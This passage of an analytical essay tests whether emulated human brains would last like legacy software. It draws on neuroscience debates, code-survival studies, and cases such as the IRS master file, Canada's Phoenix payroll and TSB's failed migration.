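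The argument is more damaging to the first premise, that a long search indicates a valuable find. Evolution is an inefficient search. Yudkowsky cited one estimate that selection can add roughly one bit of design per generation, though he mentioned another argument for a faster rate. At the slower rate, with twenty-year generations, the five million years since the split from chimpanzees would have added only about 30 kilobytes. A search can take an enormous amount of effort because the method is bad, so that effort is a poor guide to how much work engineers would have to do.

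None of this limits what a person learns. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the genome to the code that trains a neural network, since that code may be far smaller than the trained network. Learning adds useful information that was in neither the code nor the genome. The 460-terabyte figure shows only that an adult brain has room for far more information than its genome supplied. It doesn't measure how much the brain has learned, because much of the wiring may be accidental.

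### What each brain learns

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in 2026, that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, does nothing useful until it learns to. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Genes still supply the other regions with learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so he doesn't regard them as a blank slate.

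Part of his evidence is that regions of the cortex look broadly alike, though they handle tasks as different as vision, language and planning. One learning procedure could produce all these abilities from different data, just as one type of neural network can learn to generate text, images or robot movements. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that appear to mix nearby signals at random. If they do, genes cannot specify in advance what any mixture means, so later stages have to learn it.

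Evidence from newborns is harder to use. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and by three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts he has explained by assuming he is right. That is a reason for him to keep working on the idea, but less of a reason for others to accept it.

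Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists would probably reject the proposal, as Byrnes acknowledges, because they think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. Zador also emphasises innate ability, noting that colts walk within hours of birth and that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit when the brainstem may be responsible for such behaviour. Their views on human knowledge are closer, since Zador describes an innate scaffolding that learning fills in. Young rats, for example, have cells ready to map their surroundings on their first trip out of the nest, but they must learn each map.

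If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a rival to the brain would be easier to design. He argues that a learning procedure is much simpler to work out than everything a trained system has learned. Engineers would need to work out only the procedure and could leave the rest to training.

The small innate part might still matter to an employer. The Asterisk essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which presents Byrnes's work, suggests that evolution built many specific training signals to teach different regions of the cortex what an animal needs. Hanson argued in the debate with Yudkowsky that chimpanzees are clever enough for many jobs but won't reliably do as they are told. Even if people learn their professional skills, the drives that make them dependable colleagues could be a small, intricate piece of old code that is hard to replace.

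### Working from object code

In 2016, Hanson debated what engineers could do with a brain they could read but not understand. His opponent was Rafal Smigrodzki, a mailing-list correspondent who had spent a few years looking for genes that wire part of the brain. In March, Smigrodzki divided the brain much as Byrnes does. He agreed that the midbrain and the parts below it were tangled and hard-wired, but thought the cortex was modular and ran a fairly uniform learning procedure. Similarly, he expected that the learning procedure of AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, would take far less space to describe than the player that training had produced.

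Hanson replied that even a small part, if complicated, could take a long time to replace. Smigrodzki agreed that such parts would be slow to decipher, because a single experiment on a mouse's genes takes six months to a couple of years, while an AI researcher can change a program and see the first results in five minutes. But he thought AI designers could ignore these parts, since they mostly handle things like signals from the gut.

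Hanson and Smigrodzki returned to the subject in June, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*. Hanson asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, all doing similar work, with only the object code available. Extracting a clean, generic financial system from them would be very hard, he said, and building a generic human mind from scans of particular brains would be the same kind of job.

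Smigrodzki answered that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles, so an engineer would need to know only those. He added that brains vary less than programs do and that whole scientific disciplines are devoted to describing them. He hoped that an em could keep its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest. As evidence that brains are modular, he described experiments in which a few hundred electrodes and some software move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord.

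Hanson replied that old statistical programs also learn, and that the problem would be the same for them. He said nobody knew whether brains were more modular than ordinary software, whether they used only a few principles without masses of necessary detail, or whether all their parts were written in one "language". He also said the electrodes were a single piece of evidence. He was right about that evidence, which shows that engineers can replace a route from the brain to a limb but not that they can edit what a person knows. But he asked Smigrodzki to prove that brains are unusually modular, and he offered no comparable evidence that they are tangled.

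For the same reason, Hanson doubts that access to emulated brain circuits would even double the pace of AI research, but he underestimates the value of running the code. Researchers could pause an em, copy it, change one connection and compare the results, so experiments that are slow on mice would be as quick as Smigrodzki's experiments on programs. An audience member at the 2011 debate observed that programmers have worked out a surprising amount of Windows without its source code. Experiments on ems would help most if designers wanted the brain's learning rules rather than the contents of one person's mind, because they could look for the same rule in many regions and many ems.

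### The reading the analogy needs

The analogy is strongest if evolution gave the brain many specialised, interlocking tools, because anyone who wanted the same abilities would then have to find equivalents for most of them. Hanson assumes something like this in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, where he says that makers of ordinary AI must find algorithms to replace nearly everything useful that a brain does.

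If most useful abilities are learned, a brain is more like the insurer's customer records than its program, though only the old program can read those records. The company might keep the program for decades to avoid losing the records. But a competitor could start without them and collect its own, just as engineers could train a new system on experience or on what people have written. An em would come already educated, which is valuable to its owner, but that education took a few decades to acquire rather than hundreds of millions of years.

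The evidence favours learning over evolution as the source of most skills that earn wages. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for tax law. Byrnes makes the same point about quantum mechanics, which people invented although it resembles nothing their ancestors dealt with. Hanson can reply that evolution made its tools general enough to reuse in new fields, and the genome has room for many such tools. But if the tools are more general, engineers should need to find fewer of them, and the length of evolution's search gives less support to the fourth premise. An adult brain could still be tangled and poorly understood, as the second and third premises require, even if competing with it were not expensive.

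## How long software lasts, by measurement

People could replace emulated brains quickly even if they are as tangled and obscure as Hanson says. We can check whether people tend to replace such systems by looking at old software, because its owners are free to replace it and sometimes record when they do.

How long software appears to last depends on whether a record follows a line of code, a whole program, or the job the program does. Suppose the insurer retires its 1985 program this year, after 41 years. The company had already removed one line, which calculated a discount for non-smokers, when it changed its discounts in 1991. The job of pricing policies continues in the new program and may well outlast that one too.

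Hanson's claim is about systems, like the insurer's program. The long life of a function is no evidence that ems would keep performing it, because an employer could move its contract work from ems to engineered AI and the contracts would still need negotiating. The best data are on lines of code, though a line is a much smaller unit than a mind. Measuring how long lines last requires deciding whether an edited line has survived. The same question applies to ems, because Hanson expects people to go on modifying human minds modestly, and a study that counts every edit as a death would miss the kind of survival he has in mind.

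### Lines of code

Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, tracked individual lines of code through 89 open-source projects, each with at least ten years of history, steady activity and some popularity. They used software to process every recorded change in order and record when 290 million lines appeared and when 207 million of them disappeared. They counted a line as gone when a programmer deleted it or changed anything in it other than the spacing.

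Many lines were still in the code when the data ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would make code look shorter-lived than it is. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the risk that a line disappears at each age from all the lines that reached that age, including those still present when the data ended. The median of the projects' median line lifetimes was 2.37 years, and the middle half of the projects had medians from 1.54 to 4.25 years.

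Young lines were most at risk. The researchers fitted a Weibull curve, in which the share of lines surviving to age *t* is exp(−λ*t*^α). If α is 1, the risk of death is the same at every age, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as lines get older. In every project, α was below 1, with a median of 0.52. At the median, a ten-year-old line has about a third of the risk of a one-year-old line.

The falling risk of removal may reflect entrenchment. Spinellis and colleagues suggest that some old lines acquire a "don't touch" status, and they found that the programmers who remove old lines tend to be more experienced. But the curve could look the same without any line becoming harder to remove. If lines in unstable parts of a program disappear early, most of the old lines left will come from stable parts.

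Pavel Gurov, an independent researcher, published two analyses of another dataset in 2026, covering 32.5 million lines of code from 120 TypeScript projects. When a programmer moves a line to another file or renames a variable in it, a simple comparison of versions shows one line deleted and another added. The June paper, *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, tried to avoid counting these changes as deaths. Gurov's software matched deleted and added lines by their similarity and counted a death only when it found no match. The median lifespan of a line was about 3.7 years.

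That figure was too high. The June analysis stopped following a line once someone rewrote it, so its median estimates how long lines would last if nobody rewrote code. In November, in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed each line through all its rewrites until a programmer deleted the last version. The median fell to 3.0 years. When he counted a move or rewrite as the end of a line's life, it fell to 1.3 years. A second set of 167 projects showed a similar gap, 1,018 days against 430. The 3.0-year median is probably still a little high, since his manual checks suggest that the matching detects only about three-quarters of deletions.

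The November paper corrects Gurov's own 3.7-year figure but does not recalculate the 2.4-year median from the earlier study by Spinellis and colleagues. Its criticism of that study is that it did not say how lines that were still alive were treated in the search for features that make lines last. The 3.0-year and 2.4-year figures also measure different things. Spinellis and colleagues count an edited line as dead, so their result is more comparable to Gurov's 1.3 years, and differences in language and age between the projects could explain why it is higher. The 2.4 years is best read as the time a line stays unchanged. Its content lasts longer, since the median rose to 2.9 years when Spinellis and colleagues tracked individual words and symbols, so that changing one no longer counted as the death of those around it.

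Gurov's data also show that most lines were deleted in bulk. Of 11 million deletions, 45% removed a whole file, and another 19% came in changes that cut more than a hundred lines from a file. Programmers were mostly deciding about features and modules, not individual lines. The risk of removal also varied widely between projects, and was 12.5 times as high in a project near the top of the range as in one near the bottom. The median for lines is therefore a poor guide to when a whole system will be retired. A program can lose most of its original lines and remain in use.

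### Products and systems

Records of whole systems are scarcer. Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data on the blog Shape of Code, has collected several sets and estimated a half-life for each. One comes from a questionnaire that Tamai and Torimitsu sent to Japanese companies with mainframes in 1991. His post *Half-life of software as a service, services* (2018) uses a public list of services that Google had shut down, and *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years* (2025) uses a similar list.

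Later that year, in *Half-life of Open source research software projects*, he used a much larger collection from *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think!*. For that paper, Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) identified 18,247 scientific software projects and recorded how long programmers kept changing them.

| Sample | What counts as a lifetime | Half-life |
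|---|---|---|
| 95 Japanese mainframe systems | Lifespan the company reported | 5.4 years |
| 134 Google services | Launch to withdrawal | 4.1 years |
| 141 Microsoft products | Launch to end of support | 7 years |
| Research code for a particular publication | First change to last change | About 2 years |
| Research code for a scientific field | First change to last change | About 4.5 years |
| Research infrastructure | First change to last change | About 6 years |

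The estimates agree more closely than the data justify. Jones calculated a half-life of 5.4 years for the Japanese systems by estimating that 88% survive each year. A survival rate of 90% would give 6.6 years, and 86% would give 4.6. His later estimate for mainframe software was 2,600 days, or about seven years. He usually gives a range of four to eight years for applications in general, which seems about as precise as anyone can be.

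The company lists have a more serious fault, since they include only discontinued products and so leave out survivors such as Excel. Jones points out that this doesn't bias the estimate if a company discontinues a steady share of its products each year, but otherwise the true half-life could be longer. In his latest summary, he therefore gives the Microsoft figure as "at least" seven years. The Google dates also make lifetimes look too short, because some services had already run for years at companies that Google bought.

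Thakur and colleagues count a research project as abandoned if nobody has changed its code for six months. A finished, working program would therefore count as abandoned even if thousands of scientists ran it every day, and an em that never needed an update would count as dead.

Nearly all the data on code lifespans come from open-source projects, as Jones says in a comment under Shape of Code's *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020), and companies may behave differently. He knows of many banking systems that lasted a year or two or never went live, but he also once worked on a system that is still in use.

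Jones suggests that mainframe systems outlasted Google's services because the mainframe market was more mature, and he expects software to change more slowly as its uses stop expanding. If he is right, software in a settled em economy would have a longer half-life than today's. But the scientific projects that started more recently faced a higher risk of abandonment than otherwise similar older ones, which suggests the opposite trend.

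### Functions that pass to new systems

Norwegian researchers have surveyed organisations about their software every five years since 1993. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, report the fifth round, from the end of 2013. Of the 96 new systems the organisations were developing, 58 (60%) were replacements for systems they already had. In the four earlier rounds, the share was between 48% and 66%. Much of what looks like new software therefore does an old job, often with few new functions for users.

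The systems being replaced were 9.1 years old on average, and in earlier rounds of the survey the average was as low as 5.5. About 13% of all systems in use were being replaced at the time. That share implies a half-life of about five years if building a replacement takes one year, and about ten if it takes two. This rough estimate, from a source that includes systems still in use, agrees fairly well with Jones's range.

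In four of the five rounds, the managers' most important reason for replacing a system was the need to integrate it with others, and in the remaining round that reason came second. This is a difficulty for Hanson, who expects a close fit with surrounding systems to protect an old design. He does allow that a closely fitted system is at risk when its setting changes a lot, and these settings apparently changed enough to create that risk within about a decade.

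COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, accounted for 49% of the main systems in the 1993 survey, 0.5% in 2003 and 6% in 2013. The rise after 2003 probably reflects a different set of respondents, since few organisations answered more than one round. Even so, these organisations seem to have moved most of their work out of the classic legacy language within about a decade.

### How a few systems get very old

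Some software systems can last for decades even if the half-life is a few years. More will last that long if the risk of replacement falls with age.

Suppose companies put 1,000 systems into service in the same year and half are gone after seven years. If the risk is constant, half of the remaining systems disappear every seven years, so the share left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/7). After forty years, or 5.7 half-lives, 19 systems (1.9%) are left.

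If the median stays at seven years but the risk falls with age, following a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, the share of systems left after *t* years is (1/2)^((*t*/7)^0.6). More systems are lost early, with 19% gone in the first year instead of the 9% expected under constant risk. But because the risk keeps falling for the rest, 139 of the original 1,000, or about 14%, reach the age of forty.

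| Years in service | Share left, constant risk | Share left, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 27% |
| 40 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 150 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1.3% |

On the constant-risk curve, a system that has already lasted 40 years has an even chance of surviving another 7, the same as a new system. On the falling-risk curve, it has an even chance of surviving another 26.

The shape of 0.6 is an assumption. The measured value of 0.52 is for lines of code in successful projects, not for systems. Jones found that constant risk fitted both the Google services and the mainframe systems well, and he fitted the same kind of curve to each type of research software after its first year. But pooling types with different half-lives produces a falling risk even if the risk within each type is constant, because the shorter-lived types disappear first. None of these datasets has enough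 very old systems to show whether risk stays constant as systems age. In the Microsoft data, products disappear faster after 22 years, but Jones doesn't know whether that is real or due to the small number of early records.

### What survivors and averages hide

Large companies run plenty of old software, but judging only by the systems still in use overstates how long software usually lasts. This error is called survivorship bias. Suppose a company builds ten systems every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts twenty. After twenty years, it will be running nine short-lived systems and twenty long-lived ones. About 69% of the systems in use will be long-lived, compared with 10% of all the systems it built.

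Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) combines mainframe lifetimes with the costs of IBM systems. From these, Jones estimates that maintaining the average application over its life costs about 0.81 times as much as developing it. But of the applications that programmers are maintaining at any given moment, 79% will have a ratio above one and 51% a ratio above five. Programmers spend most of their careers on these exceptions, which helps explain why, as Jones reports, they object when he tells them how short the typical application's life is.

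The same bias affects the legacy analogy, because it starts from legacy systems, which got that name by surviving. People rarely discuss the tangled, valuable, poorly understood programs that somebody replaced in their eighth year, but an estimate of how long ems would last should count those too.

Hanson can fairly answer that the average program is a poor comparison for a brain. Most programs are small and few people depend on them, whereas a brain is enormous and, on his account, a whole economy would have adapted to it. The relevant half-life is that of the most valuable systems, and several studies suggest it is longer. Thakur and colleagues found that scientific infrastructure had about a 45% lower risk of abandonment than code written for a publication, after adjusting for size, team and the number of other projects that relied on it. More dependent projects lowered the risk further.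 Swanson and Dans (2000), in *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort*, studied 758 systems in 54 organisations and found that larger systems had longer expected remaining lives, although they did not measure actual retirements.

*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) summarises the two studies whose results differ most. Ait and colleagues followed 1,127 repositories and found more than half inactive within four years. Miller and colleagues looked only at widely used JavaScript packages and found that 15% were abandoned within six years. At a constant rate of abandonment, their half-life would be about 26 years.

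This is the best support for Hanson in the lifetime data, but survivorship bias again explains part of the contrast. A package needs time to become widely used, so a sample of widely used packages leaves out those that failed early. Ems would pass the same filter only after they had been in use for a while.

Importance doesn't always make so much difference to how long software lasts. *Software should live longer* (Zvegintzov, 1998) cites a mean age of 9.4 years for applications of fundamental importance to their organisations, up from 4.75 in 1980. These systems were still running, so the figure is their age so far rather than their full lifetime. If organisations had added systems at a steady rate and the risk of retirement had been constant, the mean age would equal the mean lifetime, and 9.4 years would correspond to a half-life of about 6.5 years. The true half-life is probably longer,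 because organisations were adding more systems every year, which lowered the mean age. The rise since 1980 doesn't necessarily mean that software was lasting longer, because business computing was less than thirty years old in 1980 and few programs could have been old.

### In economic doublings

World output has grown by roughly 3.5% a year after inflation since 1960, doubling about every twenty years. Hanson's round figure for the doubling time in the industrial era is fifteen years. The oldest large systems still in use, such as the US tax agency's master file of individual taxpayers, date from around 1960, so they have lasted through a little over three doublings at the actual rate of growth, or between four and five by Hanson's figure.

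Typical software systems have not lasted through even one doubling of the economy. Their seven-year half-life is about a third of a twenty-year doubling and just under half of a fifteen-year one. The 26-year half-life for widely used packages is between one and two doublings. In an em economy that doubled every month, the equivalent of the seven-year half-life would be ten days to two weeks, although a fast em might experience several decades in that time.

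If Hanson's "fewer than ten" doublings means two or three, a few old programs show that software can last that long, though not that it commonly does. If it means six or eight, software has not existed long enough to provide any record.

Extrapolation can't fill the gap, because the result depends on whether risk stays constant or falls over time. In the illustration above, a system that has run for 66 years has about a one in 700 chance of running for another 66 if risk is constant, and about a one in four chance if it falls. Anyone who expects ems to last through many doublings is assuming that risk falls, which the measurements of whole systems don't establish.

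It is also unclear whether software's lifespan should be measured in years or in doublings of the economy. The world economy has grown fairly steadily throughout the history of software, so the data cannot show which of the two makes a system obsolete. Hanson could argue that both measures understate how much change old programs have survived. Engineers have roughly doubled the number of components on a chip every two years, so a program from 1960 has lasted through more than thirty doublings of its hardware. But this mostly shows that people can move old software onto better machines, whereas an em's rival would run on the same machines as the em and have better software.

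## Very old systems, emulators and failed replacements

A few programs from the 1960s are still running, which a half-life of about seven years doesn't explain. Public auditors have tracked some of them for decades and recorded why their owners keep them. Those reasons would keep an em in work only if they apply to workers as well as to record-keeping software.

### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s that assesses tax and generates refunds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that virtually all other IRS applications depend directly or indirectly on the file's output. Some of the file's code is in COBOL and some is in assembly language, in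 which each line typically stands for one machine instruction. Assembly is source code, but it is not much easier to follow than object code.

The assembly code that the IRS has been trying to convert is only about 200,000 lines long, according to a 2018 GAO report. That is roughly a tenth the length of the program that would fit in the human genome if 90% of the genome is junk. The case fits Hanson's warning that even a small amount of tangled code can take a very long time to replace.

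The first attempt at a replacement was the Customer Account Data Engine. In 2004, a GAO official called it the "linchpin modernization project" because so many other systems relied on the file (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2006, according to Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die*, the IRS decided to build on its old systems instead of replacing them completely. It abandoned the engine in 2009 and began a successor the same year. The successor's expected completion date has changed repeatedly.

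| Date of statement | What the IRS or its officials expected |
|---|---|
| Early plans | New versions of selected functions by 2014, later put back to 2023 |
| October 2017 | A new core within five years, given more staff and money |
| 2021 | Full replacement by 2030 |
| January 2023 | No known date |
| September 2024 | Completion in fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | Work paused while the agency reconsidered its priorities |
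| January 2026 | All IT modernisation finished by 2028, according to a former acting commissioner |

By 2024, the IRS was testing a Java version of the file's two most complex programs. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, describes the tests in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024). The new code had to produce the same outputs as the old, so the testers compared the outputs and investigated the differences. Some were due to mistakes in the Java code, and others to inconsistencies in the old system's data that were harmless in the old system but stopped the outputs from matching.

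The IRS had wanted 38 defect-free processing cycles before running the old and new systems side by side. When the team couldn't manage that in time, the agency decided to start anyway and fix defects as it went, with the old system as a fallback. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the agency then put off the switch until after the 2025 filing season. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), a former commissioner compared the job to having to "fix your plane while in flight". A mistake in the middle of filing season could hold up millions of refunds, and Congress keeps changing the rules the code has to apply.

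The delay in replacing the file reflects the agency's priorities as well as the obscurity of the code. In 2017, the IRS's chief information officer estimated that replacing the core would take 50 to 60 employees and about $85 million a year for five years. But the agency had too few people who understood both assembly language and tax processing to maintain the old system while building the new one, and it paused 7 of the programme's 15 projects. It later suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to higher priorities, as GAO found in *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*.

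The old system was also cheap and usually worked. In fiscal year 2016, the IRS spent $14.3 million on the master file and $182.6 million on its replacement, and the master file met all five of its performance targets. By September 2024, the agency had spent $2 billion on the replacement, enough to run the master file for about 140 years at the 2016 rate. That rate probably excludes the shared mainframes, which GAO lists separately, and it doesn't include the cost of failures. On the 2018 filing deadline, a master file failure stopped taxpayers from making payments.

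Michael Faulkender, the former acting commissioner who gave the latest date, joked that "for 35 years, the IRS was five years away from its IT modernization." He also argued that working code no longer needs updating because AI can program in the old languages, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*. The agency now aims to build a common interface to about 18 systems that each hold part of a taxpayer's information. If that works, the IRS could call its technology modern while still running much of the 1960s code.

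### How often old systems get replaced

GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. GAO withholds their names, but the oldest belongs to the Department of Defense, which had no documented plan for modernising it.

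The second oldest, at 59 years old, is a Treasury system written in COBOL and assembly language. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies it as the Business Master File, which holds the tax accounts of businesses. It costs $332 million a year to operate. The IRS first estimated that a replacement would cost $549 million, and an independent assessment then put it at $1.25 billion. Even at the higher price, a new system that halved the operating cost would pay for itself in under eight years. The IRS didn't begin the work until April 2024, and it paused that project too in 2025. The price of a replacement seems a poor explanation for this system's long life.

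*Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) repeats GAO's decades-old warning that federal IT investments fail too often. GAO's lists of critical systems give a rough idea of the success rate. In June 2019, it named the ten legacy systems most in need of modernisation. By February 2025, agencies had finished three, which FedScoop reports were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or longer, and one had no completion date. If agencies kept replacing the systems at the same rate, half would be gone after about eleven years. But ten systems are a small sample, and GAO chose them because they were in a bad state.

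Easier cases attract less attention. For the 2019 review, 24 agencies gave GAO 94 examples of successful modernisation from the previous five years. GAO described five of them, including a conversion of old code into a modern language, and the agencies reported savings. The agencies chose the examples and reported the benefits themselves, so they don't give a success rate, but they do suggest that the master files are unusual even within the US government.

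### Two damaging replacements

In 2016, the Canadian government replaced a 40-year-old payroll system with one called Phoenix. Some employees immediately received too much pay, too little, or none. As the Office of the Auditor General of Canada explains in *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), the government hadn't simplified its many pay rules first. It customised Phoenix to apply them, but some types of pay still needed manual work. At the same time, it eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers in individual departments and created 550 positions, 460 of them for advisers, at a central office in New Brunswick.

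In September 2025, that office still had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions affecting over 133,000 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, reports in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) that the number of transactions waiting in March 2026 was 65% below the January 2018 peak.

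Phoenix initially cost 309 million Canadian dollars, according to iNFOnews' *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. Fixing its problems cost more than 5 billion, according to a senior official's estimate cited in Global Payroll Association's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*. Global News reported that the government now plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce for at least 4.2 billion, a figure the auditor general called "rough" and expects to rise.

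The Canadian government changed its pay software and its staff together when it introduced Phoenix, though the story is usually told as a warning about replacing old software. The advisers processed pay, answered questions and corrected errors, and they probably knew many exceptions that nobody had built into a program. Part of what Canada lost was their knowledge. That helps Hanson's case a little, because an em would keep that sort of knowledge.

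TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds, under a contract that let it keep using them until 2024. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the bank's regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the old platform as stable and resilient. TSB could have had another company run a copy of it. Instead, the bank chose a new version of a platform that its Spanish parent company already used, partly to save money and partly to gain more control over changes.

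In April 2018, TSB moved most of its customers to a new platform in a single operation that it couldn't reverse. The platform had two data centres that were supposed to work together, but TSB's contractor tested only one. The data arrived safely (Morgan Lewis, 2022), but the platform then failed in branches, on the telephone and online. Problems lasted until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million.

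The TSB failure is weaker evidence for the legacy argument than its notoriety suggests. It happened because engineers had set up new systems wrongly and not tested them properly, not because anyone had misread a rule in the old code. A more cautious bank could have moved its customers in stages.

Neither owner went back to the old system. Canada kept paying people through Phoenix and is now replacing it with something newer. A replacement can therefore go very badly and still lead to the old system's permanent retirement. Fear of such failures may delay the next owner's decision to replace a system, but in data on how long software lasts, Canada's old payroll system counts as retired after forty years.

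### Old machine code on new hardware

An old program can outlast its computer if something else can run the same machine code. IBM has kept its newer mainframes compatible with programs from the 1960s. If no compatible machine exists, the owner can use an emulator.

The simplest emulators read one old instruction, work out what the old processor would have done with it, and make the same change to a copy of the old machine's memory. Then they move to the next instruction. This is slow, because each old instruction takes several new ones. Faster emulators translate a whole stretch of old instructions at once and store the translation for reuse. Both methods leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

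Apple has changed the type of processor in its Macintosh computers three times, and each time it supplied an emulator or translator so that existing programs would still run.

| Change of processor | Software that ran the old programs | Years of support |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola 68000 family to PowerPC, 1994 | An emulator built into the operating system | 1994–2007 |
| PowerPC to Intel, 2006 | Rosetta | 2006–2011 |
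| Intel to Apple's own chips, 2020 | Rosetta 2 | 2020 to about 2027, then only for some older games |

Apple used emulation as a temporary measure. Most software companies still had their source code, so they could compile it for the new processor, and customers preferred the faster native versions. Apple then removed the emulator, and programs that nobody had recompiled stopped working on new Macs even if people still wanted them.

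Emulation has sometimes lasted much longer in business computing. When IBM launched its System/360 mainframes in 1964, it offered emulation of its older 1401 computer so that customers could move first and rewrite their programs later. Some kept using the old programs for many years. Unisys, another mainframe manufacturer, stopped making its own processors in the 2010s. It now sells Intel machines with software that imitates those processors, and its customers run programs for operating systems whose designs go back to the 1960s. Other companies sell emulators of discontinued minicomputers to factories whose control programs still work.

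These customers stay because a rewrite would be expensive and a mistake could stop a factory or a bank. Some no longer have usable source code. An em never had source code, so no native version of it could exist, and it would need the emulator for as long as anyone wanted to run it.

This supports Hanson on one point, that a change of hardware need not kill ems even though it kills many programs. But an emulator doesn't protect a program from competitors, and an employer could choose engineered AI even while the em still ran perfectly well. Apple's customers also depended on Apple to maintain the emulator. A large population of ems could easily pay to maintain its own, but if engineered AI took most of their work, the cost would fall on fewer and fewer of them.

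### Whether an em would have the same protection

The master file contains rules that its owners can't easily reconstruct, which helps protect it from replacement. An em would have a weaker form of this protection, since experienced workers also follow rules that nobody has written down. It would be weaker partly because the IRS needs its new code to match the old outputs almost exactly, so that a taxpayer's bill doesn't depend on which program calculated it, while an employer who replaces a contract negotiator doesn't expect the successor to produce identical contracts. An em can also explain some of what it does and help train its replacement.

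A shortage of experts would matter less for replacing ems than it does for replacing old software. The IRS needed the few people who understood its assembly code both to maintain it and to convert it. *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes the same difficulty at banks with tangled "spaghetti systems". Engineers training an AI negotiator need examples of good contracts and some way to judge the results, but they don't need anyone who understands the circuits of the em it replaces.

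An em's data would also be less of an obstacle to replacing it. The master file holds the official record of what each taxpayer owes, but firms already keep their official records outside their workers' heads, because workers leave. An em's memories of its clients, such as which one always threatens to sue, would be useful but seldom indispensable.

The difference is greatest for connections to other systems and the risk of interruption. Almost everything at the IRS depends on one file, whereas a firm with a thousand ems has a thousand jobs that it can reassign separately. It could give engineered AI one job, compare the results for a month, and stop if they were worse. It could also store a copy of the displaced em and restart it if necessary, a much better fallback than TSB had. Hanson's point about the fit between human minds and institutions still holds for ems as a group, but no employer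 has to replace the whole group at once.

Unlike a ledger, ems could learn new rules. When Congress changes a tax, programmers must alter the master file, but a tax clerk can read the new instructions. In the Norwegian surveys, the main reason for replacing old systems was usually that they were hard to integrate with others, and a worker who can learn new software avoids some of that difficulty. But an em could also resign. Unless another copy agreed to take the job, the employer might then turn to engineered AI, even if the em did the work better.

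Budgets and politics could either shorten or prolong the use of ems. The IRS can keep a system for sixty years because it has no competitors. Hanson's argument is about competitive users, who would have less time to delay replacing ems, so ems might last longer in government than in private firms. Ems might also defend their own jobs. In Canada, the government and the public-service unions had not agreed on most of the proposed simpler pay rules by September 2025, so the government is paying almost 4 million Canadian dollars a year for additions to Dayforce that can apply the old rules. Unlike software, ems could bargain for themselves as these unions do, if the law gave them the right.

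An em would be most like a core ledger if a firm used copies of a single mind in thousands of jobs. Other software and workers would adapt to that mind's habits, and the firm might come to rely on all the copies making the same judgements. Even then, the firm could retire one copy while the rest kept working.

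## Whether old software and old minds decay

Legacy systems last because they are hard to replace, but most of them are also hard to change. If an insurer's old program can't handle a new kind of policy, the company may have to replace it whatever the cost. If emulated minds grow rigid in the same way, employers would have a similar reason to stop using them.

Hanson believes that minds grow rigid. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that systems that adapt to a context tend to become more fragile and "harder to readapt to new contexts". He sees this tendency in software, product designs, species, single cells and brains.

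A software file could keep every bit intact for a century and still rot, Hanson says in *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. It rots because people keep wanting new things from the program. Suppose the insurer starts selling policies in a second currency. Its programmers change the premium calculation, the customer letters and the payment records, and the three changes have to be consistent. From then on, nobody can safely alter one without checking the other two. After enough such changes, even a small request requires work throughout the program. Refactoring removes some of these links, but Hanson says it becomes less effective with repetition.

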